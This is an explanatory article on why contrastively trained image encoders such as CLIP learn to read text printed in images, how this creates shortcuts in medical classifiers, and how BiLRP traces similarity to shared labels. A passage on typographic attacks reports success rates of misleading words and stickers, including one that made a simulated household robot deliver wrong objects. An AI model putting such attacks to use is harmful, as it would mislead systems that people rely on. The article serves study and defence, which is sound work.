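# How text in and around images shapes CLIP embeddings, and what this does to medical image models

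## CLIP, image embeddings and the text printed on medical images

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that relates images to written descriptions. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first CLIP models on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Other groups have since built CLIP-style models for medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and microscope slides. They use these models to search image collections and as a base for diagnostic classifiers.

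CLIP models also learn to read text inside images. Radford and colleagues list this task, optical character recognition, among those their models picked up during training. Clinical images often have letters, words and lines on top of the anatomy, so a model can represent two X-rays as similar because the same label is printed on both. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports this in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for radiology.

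### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

A CLIP model consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder takes in pixels and is either a ResNet, which slides small filters across the image, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them. The text encoder takes in a caption. Each network ends in a linear projection that produces a vector, called the embedding of the image or text. Image and text embeddings have the same length, usually several hundred numbers.

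Since all embeddings have the same length, it is possible to compare any two of them. CLIP does so with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula can compare an image with a caption or with another image. For example, an image search computes the embedding of one X-ray and ranks an archive by cosine similarity to it.

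An embedding summarises the whole picture, and cosine similarity reduces two embeddings to one number. Two chest X-rays might score 0.9 because both show the same cloudy patch in the lung or because both have the same stamp in the corner, and it's impossible to determine which from the score alone.

### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the two encoders so that matching images and captions get similar embeddings and mismatched ones do not. The model processes a batch of N image–caption pairs at a time. There are N × N ways to combine these images and captions, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, write out the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) in full. In shorter notation it is

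$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(\log p_i+\log q_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, so s_ii belongs to a real pair, and τ is a number called the temperature. The first fraction, p_i, is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i among all N captions. If p_i is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0 and the image adds almost nothing to the loss. The second fraction, q_i, is the probability that the model assigns to the correct image for caption i among all N images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so random guessing would give a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

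The temperature τ determines how much a small difference in cosine affects the caption probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, where a caption whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable. The temperature is learned during training, but they capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable. At the cap, the same gap of 0.1 makes the caption about 22,000 times as probable.

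OpenAI first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption. Training it to predict only which caption belongs to which image was about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words as an unordered set. The loss compares images with captions, never with other images. Two images get similar embeddings indirectly, because similar captions pull them toward the same place.

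### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

The simplest way to classify an image with CLIP is zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of normal lung" and a similar one for pneumonia, and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

With labelled images at hand, researchers often train a downstream classifier instead. They freeze the image encoder, so that its weights stay fixed, and run every labelled image through it once. Then they fit a small model to the resulting embeddings. A linear classifier computes a score

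$$s=w\cdot z+b$$

where z is the embedding, w holds one weight for each number in it and b is an offset. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a positive score means "disease" and a negative one means "no disease". Training only has to find w and b, so a few hundred images can be enough.

Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, give a typical example. They set aside a fifth of 780 breast ultrasound images in three classes for testing and fitted a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin) to the embeddings of the rest. Accuracy was 82% with embeddings from the medical model MedSigLIP and 78% with embeddings from a general CLIP model. Each figure had a spread of about two points, so the difference is not large.

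The classifier receives only the encoder's embedding of the picture, so it can use the outline of a tumour only if the encoder recorded it. If the encoder recorded a printed label more strongly, and the label correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, the classifier will put weight on the label. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that this makes a flaw in a base model more serious than one in a model for a single task, since many classifiers can inherit it. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the same dataset for testing, doesn't expose the problem because the held-out images tend to carry the same printed labels.

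### How the medical models are built

Of the four best-known medical CLIP models, only PubMedCLIP starts from CLIP's own weights. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021), in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, continued training CLIP on ROCO, a collection of over 80,000 radiology images from PubMed articles. The images include X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and mammograms, and the captions average about 20 words. They kept CLIP's loss but used batches of 64, so each image was compared with 63 wrong captions instead of 32,767. Kauffmann and colleagues describe PubMedCLIP's training data as a very large collection of X-ray scans, which is misleading because ROCO includes other kinds of scans and is tiny next to CLIP's 400 million pairs. Most of what PubMedCLIP learned probably came from CLIP's original training on web data.

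BiomedCLIP uses far more medical data. Zhang and colleagues collected 15,282,336 figures and captions from open-access papers in PubMed Central. Their image encoder starts from a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and their text encoder starts from PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical papers. They raised the maximum caption length from 77 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) because figure legends are long. In a side experiment, they started from CLIP's weights instead. That version picked the right caption for a figure 81.6% of the time on their validation set, compared with 82.9% for the released design and 11.8% for CLIP without medical training. The two medical versions also had different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

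In *MedCLIP*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, so the model does not start from CLIP either. They also changed the loss, because the standard contrastive loss treats one patient's report as a wrong caption for another's X-ray, even if both patients have pneumonia and nearly interchangeable reports. Instead, they used software to extract 14 types of finding from the report sentences, and set the target similarity by how much these overlap with the findings in the image labels. Any image can then be paired with any sentence, so n image–report pairs, m images with only labels and h separate sentences give (n + m) × (n + h) training pairs. The images came from two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

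The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced MedSigLIP, the image encoder inside Google's medical chat-style model, MedGemma. MedSigLIP is based on SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues trained in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). SigLIP judges each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, without dividing probability among all the captions in the batch. To make MedSigLIP, Google continued training SigLIP on over 33 million medical pairs, of which 32.6 million contained small patches of microscope slides. It kept the original web data in the mix and gave the medical data a weight of only 2%, so the model still saw mostly web images during its medical training.

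All four models are in current use. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) compares them with CLIP on zero-shot classification of chest X-rays, and the last column below gives the resulting F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual findings that the model detects. The scores here are averaged over many findings.

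| Model | Image encoder starts from | Medical training data | Loss | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | random weights | no dedicated medical set | contrastive | 11.5% |
| PubMedCLIP | CLIP | about 80,000 radiology figures with captions | contrastive | 9.7% |
| BiomedCLIP | ImageNet model | 15.3 million figures with captions | contrastive | 15.4% |
| MedCLIP | ImageNet model | chest X-rays, labels and report sentences | semantic matching | 14.0% |
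| MedSigLIP | SigLIP | over 33 million pairs, mixed with web data | pairwise sigmoid | 22.4% |

PubMedCLIP scored slightly below the model it started from, though the confidence intervals overlap. The encoders can also do better than the chat-style models built on them. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MedSigLIP beat MedGemma by about 10 percentage points on average across four sets of skin images, using only the similarity between each image and the class names.

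### Where printed text comes from

Chest X-rays usually have a side marker, often the letter "R" next to the patient's right side, so that a reader who finds fluid around one lung can report which lung it is. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes X-rays on which the "R" appears in different fonts, or is missing because someone left it out or cropped it. A classifier in that study relied heavily on the "R" to predict COVID-19. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, such as newer machines that add the letter more often, or different placement of the letter for patients who lie face down, as many COVID-19 patients did.

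X-rays can also carry marks that identify the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether pneumonia detectors work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) report in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that one model had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Such a mark is useful for record keeping but unrelated to lung disease. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the model could still predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

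Ultrasound images have text and drawings on the scan itself. Some of the breast images that Takeda and Sakai used include the words "BREAST" or "AXILLA" (the armpit), and others have measurement lines across the tumour. The lines contain medical information, because they show that someone found something worth measuring. But a classifier that uses them is relying on that person's judgement, which isn't available for a new scan that nobody has measured.

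About half of the images in BiomedCLIP's training set are journal figures with several panels, usually labelled with letters such as "A" and "B". Zhang and colleagues wrote software that finds these letters and cuts the figures into 46 million separate image-text pairs, but they used these pairs only to count image types. They trained BiomedCLIP on the uncut figures. The training set also has many charts, tables and forms, which consist largely of text.

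Whether printed text is legitimate information depends on the task. The printed word "AXILLA" is a good clue for sorting scans by body region, but it is at best indirect evidence of whether a lump is malignant, and a classifier should not rely on it instead of the tissue.

### Printed text, captions and prompts

Printed text is part of the pixels, so it reaches the image encoder whenever the model processes the image. A caption is a separate input that the text encoder handles. In medical models it may be a figure legend or a radiology report, and it shapes the image encoder's weights during training. When a hospital later runs a downstream classifier on a new X-ray, the classifier receives no caption, but any text stamped on the film is still in the image. Text in the prompt of a chat-style model causes a different failure. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language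 Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) cut GPT-5's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.83 to 0.18 by supplying clinical text from patients with the opposite diagnosis.

### Shortcuts and the Clever Hans effect

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not reliably elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned the positions and not the shapes. A test on data that resembles the training data can't show which one the network learned, since position and shape both give the right answers there.

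The Clever Hans effect is a correct output that rests on a shortcut, which Kauffmann and colleagues call being "right for the wrong reasons". The name comes from a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see their faces. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a well-known case in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, because many of the horse photographs in a popular image competition had one. The organisers and participants overlooked the tags for years.

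Testing a model at a second hospital catches some shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 classifiers that appeared accurate failed on X-rays from new hospitals. They also warn that a model may pass such a test while still relying on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at the second hospital too.

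## Why contrastive training rewards reading text in images

During contrastive training, an image encoder lowers the loss by capturing whatever helps distinguish an image's caption from the others in the batch. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a book title or a company name. An encoder that can read those words will match images to their captions more often than one that only recognises objects.

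### A worked example

In an invented example, a batch contains two photographs of garbage trucks that are identical except for the company name on the side. One truck has the name "Alder", and its photograph is captioned "a garbage truck from Alder". The other has the name "Norwick", and its photograph is captioned "a garbage truck from Norwick".

Suppose that the encoder recognises garbage trucks but can't read. It gives both photographs the same embedding, so for either caption the model has to assign each photograph a probability of 1/2. When it starts from a photograph and chooses a caption, favouring "Alder" would help with one truck and hurt at least as much with the other, so the best it can do is again 1/2. With all four probabilities at 1/2, the loss is

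$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(4\ln\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

Now suppose that the encoder also reads the names. Each photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other one. At a temperature of 0.01, each correct match gets the probability

$$p=\frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01}+e^{0.20/0.01}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}\approx 0.99995$$

and the loss falls to −ln p, or about 0.00005. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would give a loss of about 0.21, so reading lowers the loss early in training too.

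The advantage of reading text grows with the number of similar pictures in a batch. If an encoder gives k photographs the same embedding, their average loss is at least ln k. Ten photographs of garbage trucks with the same embedding, in a batch of 32,768 pairs, would therefore have an average loss of at least 2.3, however well the encoder separates trucks from everything else.

Reading can also stop the encoder from learning other things. The loss pulls a photograph toward its own caption with a strength of (1 − p)/τ. This is 0.5/0.01, or 50, for the encoder that can't read, and about 0.005, roughly 11,000 times weaker, for the one that can. Once the encoder can match these two pairs by reading the name, training on them teaches it almost nothing else about the trucks.

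The contrastive formula rewards any visual feature that helps match images to their captions, not just text. If the captions mentioned a green truck and a white truck, the model could use colour to match them. Reading is unusually useful because the same skill works for thousands of different names, including names that are rare in the training data.

### How researchers discovered the habit

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found individual units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. According to *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), Goh and colleagues also showed that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. This is called a typographic attack.

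CLIP models remain vulnerable to misleading words in images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) tested five of them on four sets of such images. Without any defence, the models chose the added word for between 31% and 53% of the images, depending on the model and the test set. Iranmanesh and Liu put stickers naming the wanted object in the simulated home of a household robot that used CLIP. The attack succeeded in 68% of 59 test runs, and in some the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

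### How often web captions repeat printed text

The worked example depends on captions that repeat what is printed in the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) measured how common such captions are in LAION-2B, a 2022 collection of about two billion captioned web images. They ran the text-recognition software DeepSolo on every image and compared the words it found with those in the caption.

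The software found printed text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. Exact matches made up 15.4% of all caption words. Including near matches, which allow for letters the software misread, raised the share to 30.5%. This is a share of words, although the paper's conclusion presents the 30% figure as a share of captions. The method treats all words alike, so a shared "the" counts as much as a shared brand name.

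Lin and colleagues then tested how much CLIP relied on the text. They painted over the repeated words, filling the area in from the surrounding pixels, and used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption. Painting over any part of an image might lower the similarity, so as a control they painted over areas where other images had text.

| Image | Average similarity to its caption |
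|---|---|
| No printed text | 0.322 |
| Printed text left in place | 0.336 |
| Repeated words erased | 0.299 |
| Control for erasing repeated words | 0.334 |
| All printed text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for erasing all text | 0.326 |

Erasing the repeated words lowered the similarity by 0.035 more than the control did. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.035 makes a caption about 32 times as probable. Some images scored higher after the erasure, probably because they had a watermark or another word unrelated to the caption.

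Lin and colleagues tested reading on its own by printing single words on plain backgrounds and comparing each image with the same word as a caption. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, gave higher similarities than OpenAI's model. Both models scored slightly higher on rare words than on common ones, which suggests that they had learned to read in general rather than just memorising the appearance of frequent words.

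There appears to be no count of this kind for the web datasets behind newer models. Later studies have mostly tested the models themselves.

### Training with and without repeated text

These measurements don't establish that repeated text causes the habit, so Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different selections of three million pairs from LAION-2B. They kept the loss and training settings the same. The table gives the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

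| Training pairs | ResNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| Only images without printed text | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Only images with printed text | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Printed text, but no words repeated in the caption | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Printed text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Printed text, all caption words repeated | 1.2% | 1.3% |

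The models became much worse at recognising objects when the captions repeated the text printed in the images, but printed text did little harm otherwise. Models trained only on images with text were better at matching printed words to captions than models trained on random selections of images. Raising the share of repeated words further did not improve their reading, perhaps because captions that consist entirely of printed words tend to be short.

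BLIP, a related model that combines contrastive training with other tasks, showed a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues tested it on TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in photographs. BLIP answered 19.1% correctly after training only on images with text, 15.4% after training on randomly selected images and 13.7% after training on images without text. The order reversed on general questions about pictures, but the differences were smaller. Training on images with text that the captions did not repeat gave only 14.0% on TextVQA, so training on images with printed words was not enough to teach BLIP to read them.

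Filtering out images with text therefore hurts performance on tasks that require reading. Logos and slogans are often part of what a picture shows, and a search for a particular brand of mints should be able to use the name on the jar.

Filtering also leaves much less data. The 2023 preprint of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* describes a CLIP model trained only on images with no detected text. After further filters for quality and duplicates, 107 million of the two billion pairs remained. The model's average similarity between printed words and matching captions was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, but its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%. Much of the accuracy gap may come from the smaller training set, since OpenAI used 400 million pairs. In tests with 12 million pairs each, leaving out images with text raised the Vision Transformer's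 accuracy from 31.4% to 37.0%.

### How filtering with CLIP spreads the habit

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to score image-caption pairs from the web and discarded those with a similarity below 0.28. Text that appears in both the image and the caption raises the similarity, so this filter favours pairs that share text. Models trained on the remaining pairs therefore see more examples that reward reading than models trained on an unfiltered sample of the web.

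The preprint compares LAION-2B with Conceptual 12M, a dataset whose makers selected images with fixed rules instead of CLIP. Printed text appeared in 37% of Conceptual 12M's images, and 6.2% of its caption words matched that text exactly, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. The comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence. They took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The model must choose between the object's name and the word on the note. In a second version of each photograph, they covered the word with the note's colour. Across 99 models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

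Several of these models had the same architecture, the same loss and about a billion training examples each, all from CommonPool, a pool of web data. The model trained on the unfiltered pool chose the right object in 88.7% of the photographs with a word, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on pairs with high CLIP similarity. With the words covered, both scored about 98%. The filter probably selected more repeated text, which would be consistent with Lin and colleagues' results, but it also changed the data in other ways. For instance, it left fewer distinct pairs, so the model trained on each one more often.

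The amount of training also matters. The handwritten words made almost no difference to seven small models trained on only about 128 million examples. With the words visible, one lost 0.6 percentage points and the other six scored slightly higher. One of those six, trained on unfiltered data, scored 88.1% with the words covered and 89.8% with them visible. These models could recognise most of the objects but apparently had not learned to read well enough for the words to mislead them. A larger model, also trained on unfiltered CommonPool data but with ten times as many examples as the billion-example models, fell from 99.5% to 74.7%. Filtering with CLIP therefore seems to strengthen a model's reliance on text, but a model can develop this reliance without the filter.

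### SigLIP

SigLIP, the basis of MedSigLIP, scores each image–caption combination on its own, which changes the calculation for the two garbage trucks but not the reward for reading. An encoder that can't read gives the "Alder" caption the same score x with both photographs, although one combination is a match and the other is not. Together they cost

$$\ln(1+e^{-x})+\ln(1+e^{x})$$

which is smallest at x = 0, where each combination costs ln 2. An encoder that reads can give the match a high score and the mismatch a low one, which brings both terms close to zero.

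SigLIP models make errors on the sticky-note test, but fewer than most CLIP models. In Westerhoff and colleagues' results, a standard-sized SigLIP model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 81.4%. OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture fell from 97.6% to 39.7%, and an OpenCLIP version trained on LAION-2B fell from 98.7% to 69.2%. Google trained SigLIP on its own web dataset, WebLI, so either the data or the loss could explain SigLIP's advantage.

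Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the loss from that of the training data by comparing SigLIP and CLIP models from a single dataset, and found average accuracies of 75.8% and 69.0%. However, Visheratin (2023) reports in *NLLB-CLIP* that the CLIP versions used existing image encoders, which stayed frozen while the text encoder learned from about 106,000 images with captions in 201 languages. The SigLIP versions presumably also started from an existing encoder. Almost all of the difference comes from the larger models, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP scored 61.4%. The smaller ones scored 77.7% and 76.7%. It is therefore still unclear whether the sigmoid loss makes a model less vulnerable to printed words.

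### Is the cause the data or the objective?

Researchers disagree about why CLIP reads text in images. Lin and colleagues trace it to captions that repeat printed text. Kauffmann and colleagues put more weight on the learning algorithm, and argue that CLIP amplifies text, faces and other identifying features because they help it match images with captions. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, likewise attribute both object recognition and reading to the contrastive objective.

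Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They laid handwritten digits over ordinary photographs and added the same digits to the end of the captions. Each photograph had its own number, unrelated to its contents. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

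CLIP and VSE++ both learned to match images with captions perfectly when the test pairs also had numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before the fine-tuning. The original photographs and captions still contained everything the models needed for the task, but matching the numbers was an easier way to lower the loss.

Bleeker and colleagues also varied where the digits appeared:

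- When only the images or only the captions had digits, CLIP's performance did not fall. VSE++ got slightly worse when the digits were only in the captions.
- When every pair had the same number, CLIP's performance did not change either.
- When the numbers came from a larger range, so that fewer pairs in a batch shared one, both models relied on them more.

The contrastive loss therefore rewards reading text in an image only when that text also appears in the caption and differs between pairs in the batch. Whether captions repeat the text depends on the data, but the loss itself rewards using it when they do. Bleeker and colleagues' digits are an extreme case, since every pair had a unique and perfectly reliable number. Text in web images is much less reliable, which may be why CLIP also learns to recognise objects.

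They also tested changes to the objective. One change also required the model to recover the meaning of the whole caption from the caption's embedding. With the same digits in the training data, CLIP then lost much less of its earlier ability, though it still relied on the digits to some extent. The objective therefore affects how far a shortcut displaces other features, even when the data stay the same.

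At least for text, Kauffmann and colleagues understate the role of the data when they attribute such effects more to the model and learning algorithm. When Lin and colleagues changed the captions but kept the loss fixed, ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 1% to 20%. Kauffmann and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without captions, but those models were also trained on different images, so the comparison can't settle the question.

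A better experiment would train four models on the same images. Two would use captions that repeat the words printed in the images, and two would use captions that describe the same scenes without those words. In each pair, one model would train with the contrastive loss and the other would learn to write the caption word by word. Researchers would then test how well each model reads text and recognises objects.

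If repeated text is the main cause, both models with repeated words should learn to read, since reading "Alder" helps a model both write and choose the caption. If the contrastive loss makes the problem worse, the contrastive model should also lose more of its ability to recognise the truck. The models without repeated words would test Kauffmann and colleagues' broader claim that the contrastive objective favours any identifying feature. If that claim is right, the contrastive model should rely more on faces or other distinctive details once the text is no longer useful.

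The two conditions also suggest which marks on medical images contrastive training would reward. A side marker such as "R" appears on so many X-rays that it does little to tell them apart. Panel letters in journal figures often appear in the legend too, but they do little to distinguish figures because most figures with several panels have an "A" and a "B". A patient's diagnosis or the name of a rare device would be far more useful for matching an image to its caption if it appeared in both. But a model that starts from CLIP's weights, as PubMedCLIP does, doesn't need medical images to learn to read, because CLIP had already learned to read from web images.

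## Tracing the similarity of two images to shared text

To find out whether two images have similar embeddings because of a shared label, researchers have to divide the similarity among the parts of both images. A method called BiLRP does this by building on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a single number computed by a network back to the pixels of one image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

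LRP starts from the network's output, such as a score of 6 for "cat", and treats that score as the relevance of the output neuron. It divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each one contributed. It then repeats the step, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write the amount that neuron k passes down to neuron i as

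$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of the connection between them. Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 6 and three neurons below it contributed 2, 2 and −1 to its input. The contributions add up to 3, so the three neurons receive relevances of 4, 4 and −2. The negative value means the third neuron lowered the output. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them.

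The amounts passed down add up to the relevance above, a property called conservation. If every layer has this property, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score, and a heatmap can show which pixels raised the score and which lowered it.

A heatmap that conserves relevance can still be wrong. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. They define LRP as a set of constraints, which several rules can satisfy with different results. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes LRP as essentially replacing the network's computations with linear approximations. The pixel values are therefore estimates that depend on the choice of rule.

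### From one image to pairs of regions

An ordinary LRP heatmap has one number for each region of one image. Explaining a similarity score takes a number for each pair of regions, one from each image, because a stamp on one X-ray can raise the similarity only if something in the other X-ray matches it. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which computes these pairwise numbers.

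The method works because the similarity is a dot product, which is the top half of the cosine formula. For two embeddings u and v with h numbers each, the dot product is

$$u\cdot v=u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_hv_h$$

LRP can divide each number u_m among the regions of the first image and each v_m among the regions of the second. Multiplying two such sums gives one term for every pair of regions. BiLRP collects these terms:

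$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x')$$

In this formula, φ_m is the part of the encoder that computes the m-th number of the embedding, and LRP(φ_m, x) is the heatmap of that number for image x. The outer product, ⊗, multiplies every entry in the first heatmap by every entry in the second and gives a table of the results. BiLRP computes one table for each number in the embedding and adds the tables together.

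An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel positions, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pairs of positions. Tracking every pair of neurons through the whole network would take far too long. With the formula above, a computer can instead run ordinary LRP h times on each image and combine the results only at the end. Eberle and colleagues saved more time by first compressing their network's output to 100 numbers. Kauffmann and colleagues add up the pixel values within each patch and draw lines between the patches that contribute to the similarity, leaving out values close to zero.

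### A worked example

In an invented example, two chest X-rays each have two regions, the lung and a stamp in the corner. The embedding has only two numbers, and LRP divides them as follows:

| | First X-ray: lung | First X-ray: stamp | Second X-ray: lung | Second X-ray: stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding number 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Embedding number 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Adding up the regions gives both X-rays the same embedding, (1.0, 0.3). Their dot product is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.09. BiLRP divides it like this:

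$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.11&0.08\\0.18&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result represent the lung and the stamp in the first X-ray, and the columns represent the lung and the stamp in the second. The pair of stamps contributes 0.72, or 66% of the similarity, and the pair of lungs contributes 0.11, or 10%. The other 0.26 comes from pairing the stamp in one X-ray with the lung in the other, because both regions affect the first number of the embedding.

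The two embeddings are identical, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. Converting the dot product to the cosine divides all four entries by the same number (here 1.09), so each entry's share stays the same.

Entries can also be negative. If the stamp raises an embedding number in one image and lowers it in the other, the product is negative and the pair makes the images less similar. If the stamp lowers the number in both, the product is positive, because both changes are in the same direction.

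### Testing BiLRP on a known answer

Nobody knows the correct way to divide a similarity for real images, so Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on an artificial task. They trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network learned this almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should connect only the matching digits.

In its simplest setting, BiLRP found the matching digits but also gave negative values to some unrelated pairs. Increasing the parameter γ, which gives more weight to positive contributions, removed most of these errors, and a small nonzero value worked best. Two simpler methods did much worse, and one of them could not distinguish matching digits from non-matching ones.

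The test is reassuring, but the network had only two hidden layers and processed no images. Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP values add up to the similarity, but only for networks made of rectifiers (units that turn negative inputs into zero) without bias terms. CLIP's ResNet has bias terms and ends in an attention layer, so its values may not add up exactly. Kauffmann and colleagues used the default settings of Zennit, a software package for LRP, and other settings could produce somewhat different pictures.

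Eberle and colleagues also found shortcuts in an older image classifier, VGG-16. It gave similar representations to successive frames of a football video, which suggested that it could follow a moving player. But BiLRP traced part of the similarity to the corner flag, which didn't move. Two drawings from early astronomy books that differed by a rotation also had a high similarity, but mainly because of fixed elements at the centre and the border.

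### Garbage trucks with a logo

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to compare CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn from images without captions. Both learn to give similar embeddings to two versions of the same photograph, each altered by random crops and colour changes. All three models had a ResNet-50 image encoder.

BiLRP traced the similarity CLIP found between two photographs of garbage trucks to a logo with text in the lower left corner of both. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the similarity came from the trucks. A fourth ResNet-50, trained with supervision on ImageNet's class labels, also matched the trucks, but it connected unrelated parts, such as the wheels of one and the roof of the other.

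The difference probably comes from how the models learn. A random crop often cuts off the corner of a photograph, so a logo there does little to help SimCLR or Barlow Twins recognise two versions of the same picture. CLIP can use the logo whenever the caption contains a related word. But the data are also part of the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier research found supervised classifiers relying on the same logos to recognise garbage trucks.

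They then tested whether the logo affects classification. ImageNet has eight classes of truck and van, including fire engines, pickups and tow trucks. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from each model and tested it on 400 images, 50 from each class. Then they added a logo like the one on the garbage truck photographs to all 400 images and repeated the test.

| Model | Original images | With a logo added |
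|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 83.2% |

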